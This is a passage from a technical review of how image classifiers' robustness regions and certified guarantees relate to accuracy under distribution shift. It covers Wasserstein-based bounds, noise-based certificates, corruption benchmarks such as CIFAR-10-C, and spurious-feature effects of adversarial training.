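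#### Pairing old and new inputs

Calculating an average displacement requires pairing each new input with the old input it came from. Real data seldom include that information, but the derivation works for any pairing in which the labels match. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the best guarantee, and that average is called the 1-Wasserstein distance.

Suppose the old inputs are the numbers 0, 2 and 6 and the new ones are 1, 3 and 6.5. Pairing them in order gives distances of 1, 1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.83, the smallest of any pairing. Now suppose 0 and 3 are labelled "cat" and 2 and 1 are labelled "dog". Matching the labels requires pairing 0 with 3 and 2 with 1, which raises the average to 1.5.

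Mathematicians enforce the matching by giving an infinite distance to any pair with different labels. W is then infinite whenever the class frequencies change. If cats rise from 50% to 60% of the data, for example, at least a tenth of the new inputs have no partner with the right label. One can still get a guarantee by leaving those inputs unpaired and counting them all as errors, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by ten percentage points.

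A related measure, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, uses the pairing with the smallest *maximum* distance and corresponds to s. A limit on the average is weaker than the same limit on the maximum. As Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, an attacker with an average budget can make small changes to images near the boundary and use the rest of the budget on images further away.

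In the exact worst case for models A and B, the attacker starts with the inputs that have the smallest radii and moves each one just far enough to cause an error. For model A, causing errors on all inputs with radii up to t uses an average displacement of 0.95t² and lowers accuracy by 1.9t. With W = 0.1, t is 0.32, and accuracy falls from 95% to 33%. The table compares these exact minimums with the simpler bound.

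| Average displacement W | A, simple bound | B, simple bound | A, exact minimum | B, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 67% | 76% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 56% | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.2 | none | 23% | 8% | 40% |

B overtakes A at an average displacement of about 0.01 by the simple bound and 0.02 by the exact minimum. Both are well below 0.1 because the attacker can concentrate the displacement on A's many fragile inputs. The simple bound gives no guarantee once W reaches 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. The exact minimum reaches zero at 0.24 for A and 0.80 for B, which are the models' average radii when misclassified inputs are assigned a radius of zero.

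#### The gap between a sample and its source

The profile comes from a finite sample of old inputs. Treating the difference between the sample and its source as a further shift works badly in high dimensions. Chu gives the distance between a sample of N examples and its source as roughly proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 3,072, increasing N from 1 to 50,000 reduces this estimate by less than half a per cent.

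It is much better to treat S(r) as a percentage estimated from a sample. The margin of error then depends on the number of inputs but not on their dimension. With 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, it is about three percentage points. A larger sample doesn't help if the inputs differ in kind from those the estimate is meant to describe.

### Why actual accuracy can be much higher

All these figures are guaranteed minimums, and the model with the higher minimum can be less accurate. Suppose every CIFAR-10 picture moves by 0.4 in a random direction and the nearest boundary is flat. Each picture then typically moves only about 0.007 towards or away from the boundary. Model A would still classify about 94% of the pictures correctly and model B about 80%, although their guaranteed minimums are 19% and 64%.

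The minimum applies when every displacement follows the worst direction. Most corruptions don't, and robustness regions can be much longer in other directions. An input can leave its region and land where the model is right again, and a shift can correct a wrong answer. So 0.1 is the distance at which B has the better worst case, but in the earlier calculation with Gaussian noise, B became more accurate only when the noise had a length of about 14.

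### Published guarantees based on the loss

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average *squared* L2 displacement, ρ, and bound the average loss instead of the accuracy. They imagine an adversary who has to pay a price γ for each unit of squared displacement. For each original input, they compute the largest value of the loss minus the price paid, over all possible displacements. Calling this value φ,

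average loss on the shifted data ≤ γρ + average of φ

The bound follows from the definition. No displaced input can have a loss greater than φ plus the penalty for its displacement, and the average penalty is at most γρ. This version applies to shifts of a given set of test examples. Extending it to the distribution that the data come from adds a statistical term that Sinha and colleagues say may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

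φ is hard to find because the loss can have many peaks. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the loss minus the penalty has only one peak, which is easy to find. ReLUs aren't smooth, so the researchers used smoother units. On MNIST they set γ to about 0.37, and the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. For the rest, the search might miss the highest point and make the calculated bound too low. When they halved γ, the condition failed for over 10% of the data, and they describe their method as a heuristic for budgets that large.

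A limit on the loss also limits the number of errors. With cross-entropy, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most 14% of answers can be wrong. A bound of 0.69 or more does not limit the errors at all. At γ = 0.37, the term γρ alone reaches 0.69 when the average squared displacement is 1.9, which corresponds to a typical displacement of 1.4. The images have an average length of 9.2. The certificate therefore covers only small to moderate shifts, as its designers acknowledge.

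Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use a simpler bound. Let L be a proven limit on how much the loss can rise per unit of displacement, for a loss between 0 and 1. Then

average loss on the shifted data ≤ average loss on the old data + W × L

If the old loss is 0.05 and L is 5, an average displacement of 0.02 raises the bound to 0.15, and a displacement of 0.19 makes it vacuous. If L is 100, a displacement of 0.0095 is enough to make it vacuous. Large values of L are the main practical obstacle. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the bound becomes extremely large for deep networks. Chu also describes such bounds as often conservative, and replaces the single slope with a curve that can level off at larger distances.

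The bound also requires a stronger assumption about labels than Gokavarapu and colleagues state. They assume only covariate shift, in which the label probabilities for each input stay the same, but their proof compares the losses at two different inputs as if both had the same label probabilities. For example, suppose the correct label is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it, and a model always answers 0. If 99% of the old inputs are at 0.49 and the rest are at 0.51, the model's error is 1%, but it rises to 100% if all the new inputs are at 0.51.

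The rule for the labels hasn't changed, and the average displacement is only 0.02. The model's answer never changes either, so L is zero and the bound allows an error of no more than 1%. The bound becomes valid again if W comes from a pairing with matching labels, but here 99% of the inputs have no such pairing. The researchers also give a separate example in which the labels themselves flip, and an arbitrarily small movement of the inputs accompanies a rise in the error from 0% to 100%.

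### A guarantee from added noise

Kumar and colleagues avoid the need for a limit on the network's slope by adding noise to its inputs. Unlike in ordinary randomized smoothing, the classifier sees only one noisy copy of each input and takes no vote. The guarantee concerns its accuracy over the whole dataset and not the stability of any one answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is

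accuracy on the shifted data ≥ accuracy on the old data − (2Φ(W/(2σ)) − 1)

The proof uses the pairing again:

1. Pair each new input with an old one that has the same label.
2. Compare the clouds of possible noisy copies around the two inputs. The closer the inputs are, the more the clouds overlap.
3. The probability of a correct answer can differ between the two inputs only by as much as the clouds fail to overlap. At distance D, this is 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1.
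4. Average over all pairs. The curve in step 3 flattens as D grows, so for a given average distance the loss of accuracy is greatest when every pair is equally far apart. This gives the formula above.

An average displacement of 0.1σ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and one of σ lowers it by at most 38. If the noisy classifier starts at 80% accuracy, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero at an average displacement of about 2.6σ, or 0.64 for σ = 0.25. More noise extends the guarantee to larger displacements but usually lowers the starting accuracy.

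For very small shifts, this guarantee is much stronger than one based on radii. With W = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the loss is at most 1.6 points, whereas model A can lose 19. Without added noise, a tiny movement can turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the input is close to the boundary, but with noise it changes the probability of a correct answer only slightly.

The method also works with other kinds of distance. A visible colour change is very large in L2, so a certificate based on pixel distances would be useless for it. Kumar and colleagues instead measure a colour shift by how many times it doubles or halves the red, green and blue intensities, and add noise to those numbers.

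One method for hue shifts rotates the colours of each picture by a random angle, with all angles equally likely. A picture and its hue-shifted copy then produce the same set of possible inputs, so the shift can't lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. A similar method, which keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

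These guarantees stay informative however large the shift, but each applies to only one kind of change. Rotating a picture's hues cannot produce fog, so a foggy picture is infinitely far from the original when distance is measured by hue rotation. The researchers name weather patterns, facial expressions and user preferences as harder cases for future work, because simple predefined distances may not describe them well.

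### Reliable regions beyond the training data

A guarantee can also hold far from all the old inputs if we know enough about the correct rule. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) consider every rule in a given family that fits the training data perfectly. If the correct rule belongs to the family and all the fitting rules give the same answer for an input, that answer must be right. The inputs on which they agree form the reliable region.

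Suppose the correct rule is a threshold on one number, and the training data have the label 0 at 0.4 and below and the label 1 at 0.6 and above. Every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits. All of these rules give an input of 1,000 the label 1, so that label is certain even though the input is far from the training data. An input of 0.5 is much closer, but its label is unknown because the rules disagree on it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how far the inputs are from the training data, so it can cover new data that don't overlap with the old data at all.

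To allow for an adversary as well, Balcan and colleagues define a *safely reliable* region. It contains the inputs that remain in the reliable region after any change of up to η. For classifiers with a flat boundary through the origin, and for a family of data distributions that includes the standard Gaussian, they prove that

share of inputs in the safely reliable region ≥ 1 − 2η − a sampling term

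when the classifier only has to give the true label of the altered input. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. The 2η comes from the band within η of the boundary on either side, where a change can carry an input across. The bound is below 80% at η = 0.1 and empty at η = 0.5, on a scale where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. It is cautious for Gaussian data, since only 38% of them are within 0.5 of the boundary.

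Under distribution shift, the share of new inputs in the reliable region is at least 1 − Θε − δ. The small numbers ε and δ depend on the amount of training data, and Θ measures how quickly rules that are nearly correct on the old data come to disagree on the new data. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees 74% if Θ is 5 and nothing if Θ is 20. A new distribution close to the old one can therefore be impossible to cover if it is concentrated where the rules that fit the old data disagree, while a distant one can still be easy to cover.

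The main limitation is the assumption about the family of rules. Balcan and colleagues relax it to allow rules with a small error on the training data, but the guarantee then covers only inputs on which all such rules agree. Neural networks are so flexible that networks fitting the same training data can disagree about most inputs far from it, which may leave only a small reliable region. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to compute that region efficiently for neural networks.

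## What experiments on shifted data found

The guarantees in the previous section rarely apply to real corruptions, which usually move a picture much further than its radius. Networks with wider regions might still do better on such pictures. To test this, researchers have trained networks in different ways and compared their accuracy on shifted data. Most use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity.

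### Gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network: ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise (standard deviation up to 0.1), adversarial training, and AutoAugment. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image changes. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from this mixture because the test includes them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

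| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
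| Average, all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Noise training and adversarial training both made models much more accurate on images with noise, glass blur or compression, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-C, where training a ResNet-50 on stronger noise raised its accuracy from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise and from 42% to 52% on glass blur, but lowered it from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on low contrast.

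Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 3.7 points, but the adversarially trained network was 8% worse on mean corruption error, another common score. This score divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios, so a small drop in accuracy can count heavily where the ordinary network made few errors. On brightness changes, for example, accuracy fell only from 95% to 87%, but the error rate rose to about two and a half times the ordinary network's.

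### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as from a bright sky to dark ground, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry the fine detail. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, affects fine detail most. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies. In their explanation, training on noise or attacks makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on the low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

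To test this, the researchers added a single wave with an L2 length of 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. In another test, the researchers added noise with a length of 8 that contained only the nine lowest of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. The two training methods seem to lengthen the robustness region in many directions but shorten it in the few directions along which fog changes an image.

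The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", which is random but has the same typical strength as fog at each frequency. Training a network on this noise lowered its accuracy in the most severe fog from 74% to 46%, and in the mildest from 96% to 91%, even though the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves. Under the account, the training should have helped with fog. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which contribute little to natural pictures, but can't do the same with low frequencies.

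### The best training budget is small

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is small enough. For *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with an L∞ budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255. Several earlier papers had concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, but Kireev et al. point out that those papers used existing robust models without adjusting the budget.

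The next table gives their results for L2 budgets.

| Corruption | No attack | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
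| Fog | 88.5% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average, all 15 | 74.6% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

A budget of 0.1 gives the best average accuracy across corruptions, but the best budget is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. Even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, lowers accuracy from 88.5% to 86.7% on fog and from 76.4% to 72.3% on contrast. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy falls by 11 points on fog and 13 points on contrast but only 1.5 points on unaltered images, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the drops on fog and contrast.

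One plausible reason for the steady decline on contrast is that lowering contrast brings all pictures closer together. If two pictures of different classes are 10 apart, cutting their contrast to a tenth leaves them 1 apart. A network that has learned to ignore changes of length 1 might then also ignore the difference between the classes.

Kireev and colleagues also found that the corruptions typically move a picture about ten times as far as the best training budget, so the training can't help just by covering the distance to the corrupted pictures. They suggest instead that pushing away the nearest part of the boundary also pushes it away in other directions. This effect could be large. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the flat-boundary formula gives a failure share of 16% at a radius of 0.1 but only 2% at a radius of 0.2, even though the noise has a length of about 5.5.

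The budget of 0.1 also reduced the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy on corrupted images from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Noise training reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when half of the images in each training batch were noisy, compared with 80.5% when all of them were. With a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 2.8 away from the original, so a network trained only on such copies has almost no training examples closer than that. Such a network's loss was lowest at about the noise level used in training and rose when there was less noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem.

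The gains were much smaller on larger photographs. On a version of ImageNet-C with 100 classes, the best L2 budget raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, a data augmentation method, reached 59.3% when combined with a term that rewards consistent predictions. Accuracy did not improve on natural shifts. It fell from 5.9% to 5.5% on ImageNet-A (photographs that models often misclassify) and stayed at 33.2% on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions). The researchers had chosen the budget that did best on corruptions, so a different one might have done slightly better on these two datasets.

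### Same training, different architectures

Robustness depends on a network's architecture as well as its training. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, evaluated all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard collection of architectures. The networks were all trained the same way, without attacks or noise, and differed only in how a few basic operations were connected. Even among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%.

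The researchers ranked the architectures by their accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption at the middle severity and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of architectures that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.2 means that they agree on 60% of pairs. The rankings for different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because many architectures probably have similar accuracies and small differences between training runs can reorder them. But a single quantity such as the radius seems unlikely to predict 15 rankings that are so weakly correlated with each other.

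Jung and colleagues also tested two measures of local sensitivity that take little compute. One is based on the Jacobian, which measures how fast each output changes with each input, and the other on the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Both predicted the ranking well for small attacks but not for larger ones. One would expect this if the slope near an input is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary.

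### Stronger and weaker versions of the same shift

CIFAR-10-C scores usually average over the five severities. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think Under Different Degrees*, examined each level separately. They added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits in ten steps, up to a standard deviation of 0.8, and trained networks only on unaltered digits and digits with the mildest noise. Besides ordinary training, they tried over 20 methods meant to help networks handle new kinds of data, including CAD, Mixup and spectral decoupling. For each method, the table shows results for the three networks, out of 20, that did best at a noise level of 0.32.

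| Network and training | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

At a noise level of 0.32, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup, but it is more than five points behind at the next level. The two ResNet-50 rows are almost equal at 0.32 and differ by 22 points at 0.48. Someone choosing between these networks by testing them at 0.32 would learn very little about how they perform in slightly stronger noise.

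Accuracy also falls faster with noise than it would if every digit were equally far from one flat boundary. In that case, a network with 97.4% accuracy at a noise level of 0.32 would still have 94% at 0.40 and 90% at 0.48. The ordinary ResNet-50 had 84% and 55%. Curved boundaries could cause this, but so could the lower limit on pixel values. Pixels can't go below zero, so noise can only brighten a black background. At a noise level of 0.40, the background brightens by 0.16 on average, and this average shift is the same for every digit.

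Li and colleagues then asked whether robustness to a strong shift guarantees robustness to a milder one. Networks trained on unaltered and very noisy digits generally handled moderate noise too, but networks trained on unaltered and steeply rotated digits could be weak at angles in between. At the smallest angles, they could be less accurate than networks trained without rotated digits. For CIFAR-10 pictures altered to look poorly lit, the result depended on how dark the training pictures were. Training on moderately dark pictures improved performance at milder darkness, but training on the darkest ones worsened it at milder levels and even on unaltered pictures.

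Geometry may explain the difference between noise and rotation. If limits on pixel values are ignored, weakening the noise in a picture moves it in a straight line towards the original. But a digit turned by 40 degrees is not on the straight line between the upright digit and the same digit turned by 80 degrees. The midpoint of that line is a picture of both digits, faint and overlaid. A robustness region could therefore contain the upright digit and the one turned by 80 degrees but not the one turned by 40 degrees.

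#### CLIP under noise and rotation

Li and colleagues also tested the pre-trained model CLIP, keeping its weights fixed and training only a new final layer for each task. CLIP did as well as networks trained from scratch on unaltered digits, but fell sharply behind them with even the mildest noise. For the ResNet-50 version, that noise widened the gap by more than 40 percentage points. On rotated digits, CLIP was slightly worse than the other networks at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that rotated images are common in CLIP's training data and noisy ones are rare.

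On photographs of 15 kinds of birds, networks pre-trained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP to both noise and low resolution, and the gap widened as the noise increased or the resolution fell. The CLIP model tested was from 2021, with one new layer trained on clean data. Training that layer on mildly noisy digits as well sometimes made pre-trained networks much more robust. Without any further training, however, CLIP is much more accurate on several shifted versions of ImageNet than models that match its ImageNet accuracy but learned from much less data.

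### Natural shifts and effective robustness

In a natural shift, accuracy on the new data usually depends on how good the model was to begin with. A better classifier tends to do better everywhere, so a raw comparison can mistake general accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary models on the shifted data against their accuracy on the original test set and fitted a curve. Then

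effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the curve predicts from the original test set

Suppose ordinary models with 70% accuracy on the original test set typically get 30% on the new data, and those with 76% get 36%. A model that gets 70% and 33% has an effective robustness of three points, although an ordinary model with 76% is still more accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, such as corruptions, often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Progress on natural shifts was generally lacking, and the main exception came from training on larger and more varied data.

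Yin, Kireev, Jung and their colleagues report accuracy on corruptions without this correction. It would not change the sign of the average gains on CIFAR-10-C at the better budgets. The networks trained at those budgets were less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images and more accurate on corrupted ones, so their effective robustness is positive for any curve that rises with accuracy on unaltered images. The correction matters much more when both accuracies fall.

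*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ResNets. The 20 networks covered two sizes and five perturbation budgets in each of L2 and L∞. The test of natural shift was ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. For the ResNet-50s, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% with ordinary training to 56.1% with the largest L2 budget, so the adversarially trained networks were bound to do worse on most other tests too.

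To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on a shifted test set by its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, where they tested noise, blur and digital corruptions but not fog, the ratio was roughly the same for all the networks. On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the shift reduced their accuracy by more than their lower general accuracy would explain.

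A ratio is a cruder correction than a fitted curve, though. If ordinary models always scored 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, a model with 75% on ImageNet would have a ratio of 0.40 and one with 60% would have a ratio of 0.25. The ratio would fall with accuracy even though neither model had any effective robustness. Comparing models with equal ImageNet accuracy would avoid this problem, and the ordinary ResNet-18 (69.8%) and the ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 1 (70.4%) are close enough to compare.

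### Spurious features

Experiments on why ObjectNet is hard provide more convincing evidence. A spurious feature, such as the water behind a duck, goes along with the correct label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes networks depend more on such features, which hurts accuracy only when a shift breaks the link between feature and label. ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds break this link, while noise leaves it intact.

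They tested this with composite pictures that keep the object and change the background. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one set, and from a picture of a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks had a larger difference than the ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks did. The ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

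A test with land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds gave similar results. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had a larger gap than the ordinary ones. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence against L2 training, but five or six out of ten for L∞ training is close to what chance would produce.

A linear model shows why the norm matters. Suppose a core feature and a background feature have the same scale and always agree in the training data. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 then makes the same predictions on this data as a model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5. But an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the first model's output by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Training against L2 attacks therefore favours the second model, which uses the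 background.

An L∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε, which shifts the output by ε whether or not the weight is spread across them, so spreading the weight doesn't improve robustness. But if the background feature's values are, for example, three times as large, a weight of one third on that feature alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift the output by only ε/3.

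In this example, the extra robustness is real as long as the background matches the label. Moayeri and colleagues produced the same effect in CIFAR-10 by tinting most pictures in five classes red and most in the other five green. The more reliable the tint was, the better an ordinarily trained network withstood attacks on test pictures with the same tints. So a network can have wider regions because it relies on a cue that the next shift will remove, and a robustness profile measured on the old data would not reveal this dependence.

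#### When attacks help

The conflict does not always occur. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed linear classifiers on synthetic data with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier, used it to attack the training data, trained a second classifier on the result, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature was useless. L∞ attacks made the second classifier more accurate when the link between the spurious feature and the label was only moderately strong, or when the link was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. When the link was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, L2 and L∞ attacks could both make it less accurate.

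A simplified calculation makes the pattern plausible. Let the core feature lean towards the correct label by μ₁, and let the spurious feature lean by μ₂ towards the correct label in a share ζ of the examples and towards the wrong one in the rest. An L∞ attack of size ε subtracts ε from both, so on average

lean of the core feature = μ₁ − ε

lean of the spurious feature = (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε

The subtraction removes a larger share of the smaller lean. When μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1.5, ε = 0.25 and ζ = 0.75, the spurious feature's lean drops from 75% of the core feature's to 67%, so using it helps a classifier less. If ζ is 0.95 instead, the spurious feature's lean rises from 135% of the core feature's to 147%. An L2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it doesn't tend to remove the weaker one in this way.

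Wang and colleagues confirmed their results with standard adversarial training, but again only for linear classifiers on synthetic data. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how easily a network can learn a feature in real pictures, so it is not yet clear which case ImageNet's backgrounds belong to. The mixed L∞ results above would fit either.

### Whether robustness itself survives a shift

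An adversary may also attack a model after its data have shifted. The model's robustness then depends on whether its regions are as wide around the new inputs as they were around the old ones. The benchmark *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 706 robust models withstood attack under 23 shifts in the data and 6 changes in the type of attack. Robustness fell severely but predictably. Models that were more robust on the original data were also more robust on the shifted data, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The paper extrapolates this line and concludes that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

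Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on images from several sources and tested them on a source left out of training. Both robustness to attacks and certified robustness carried over to the new source, but how well they did so had little to do with how similar the sources looked. Visual similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether an old profile still applies. In a medical application, adding adversarial examples to the training data made robustness carry over much better and barely affected ordinary accuracy.

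The two studies are compatible, since robustness can partly carry over to shifted data and still drop substantially. Together they suggest that a profile measured on the original data is useful for ranking models by their robustness to attacks on shifted data, but overestimates how robust they will be. Neither result implies that the same ranking holds for accuracy without an attacker.

### Representation geometry as a predictor

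Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, instead look for signs of robustness inside the network, in the features it computes for familiar images. For each class, they link images whose features are close neighbours, then compute two properties of the resulting graph, neither of which requires shifted data. "Torsion" reflects how many redundant connections the graph has as a whole, and curvature measures how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap.

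They computed both for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Across the checkpoints, accuracy on shifted data had a rank correlation of −0.88 with torsion and 0.68 with curvature. Two simpler measures correlated more strongly with accuracy. The correlation was 0.93 for anisotropy, which here means how unevenly the features spread out and is unrelated to the shape of robustness regions, and −0.91 for the length of the feature vectors. The reported p-values are also inconsistent with a single set of checkpoints. The p-value for the 0.68 correlation implies about 20 checkpoints, while the p-value for a correlation of 0.11, for another measure in the same comparison, implies about 130.

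The larger problem is that accuracy on both original and shifted data rises as networks train, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy on shifted data. Hazratian and Zia's main comparison does not adjust for accuracy on the original data. When they used the measures to select a checkpoint, selecting by torsion gave the best one, at epoch 199 with 89.8% accuracy. That was apparently the end of training, so keeping the final network would have worked as well. Selecting by a score that combines both measures gave epoch 160, with 86.3%, and selecting by curvature alone gave epoch 60, with 71.3%.

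A second test, on corrupted pictures from another dataset, was more favourable to the measures. The best checkpoint came early, at epoch 40, with 33.0% accuracy. The checkpoints selected using the measures, from epochs 20 and 60, were both within 0.6 percentage points of it. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the accuracy of the other checkpoints were also given.

### Training budget as a stand-in for shape

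In most of these experiments, the researchers varied how they trained the networks but did not measure the resulting regions. The training budget is an imperfect substitute for that measurement, because the same budget can produce different profiles in different architectures, and researchers can't tell from the budget how far a region extends in each direction. A larger budget also lowers ordinary accuracy, so its effect on shifted data combines the effects of wider regions and a weaker classifier.

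A few studies came closer to measuring shape. Yin and colleagues measured error rates along individual wave patterns, which gives a rough idea of how far the region extends in each of those directions, but they used waves of a fixed magnitude and did not look for the distance at which the answer changes. Kireev and colleagues attacked four of their CIFAR-10 networks at L2 distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives upper bounds on four points of each profile. Decision Region Quantification directly compares the regions around a shifted picture, but it does so to correct the answer rather than to compare models.

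Jung and colleagues published the most complete data. For every architecture, the data include accuracy under attack at up to 11 distances and accuracy on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Anyone could use these results to find networks that have equal ordinary accuracy but whose accuracy changes differently with attack distance, and check which are more accurate under each corruption.

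## Which deployment settings suit which profile

Wider robustness regions help with some shifts and hurt with others, so a deployer has to choose a profile for each setting. The deployer can narrow the choice by asking four questions.

1. *How large are the changes, and how common?* For corruptions, a deployer can sometimes measure both by photographing the same objects under the old and new conditions. Rare changes favour a narrow model. In the earlier example, a quarter of all inputs had to move by 0.4 before model B's guarantee caught up with model A's. Natural shifts offer no such pairs of pictures, so a labelled sample of the new data is a better guide than a radius.
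2. *Does anyone choose inputs to cause errors?* If so, the radius matters, at least in the directions the adversary controls. If not, the failure share under realistic changes is more informative.
3. *What does each kind of error cost?* The profile S(r) counts all errors equally, but a filter that lets an advertisement through usually does less harm than one that deletes a job offer.
4. *Can the system abstain, and can its developers retrain it?* A model that can pass doubtful inputs to a person needs less width than one that must always answer. If developers retrain it every week, its regions only have to cope with a week's worth of change.

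### Stable sensors and bounded inputs

A camera on a production line photographs the same kind of part under the same lamp all day, so changes tend to be small, and someone can clean the lens when it gets dirty. If a random 2% of the pictures move by 0.4 and the rest don't move, model A's guaranteed accuracy is 93% and model B's is 80%. A sharp and narrow profile like model A's, with a check for unusual inputs, therefore looks like the better choice. This conclusion is inferred from the arithmetic of profiles, not from factory results.

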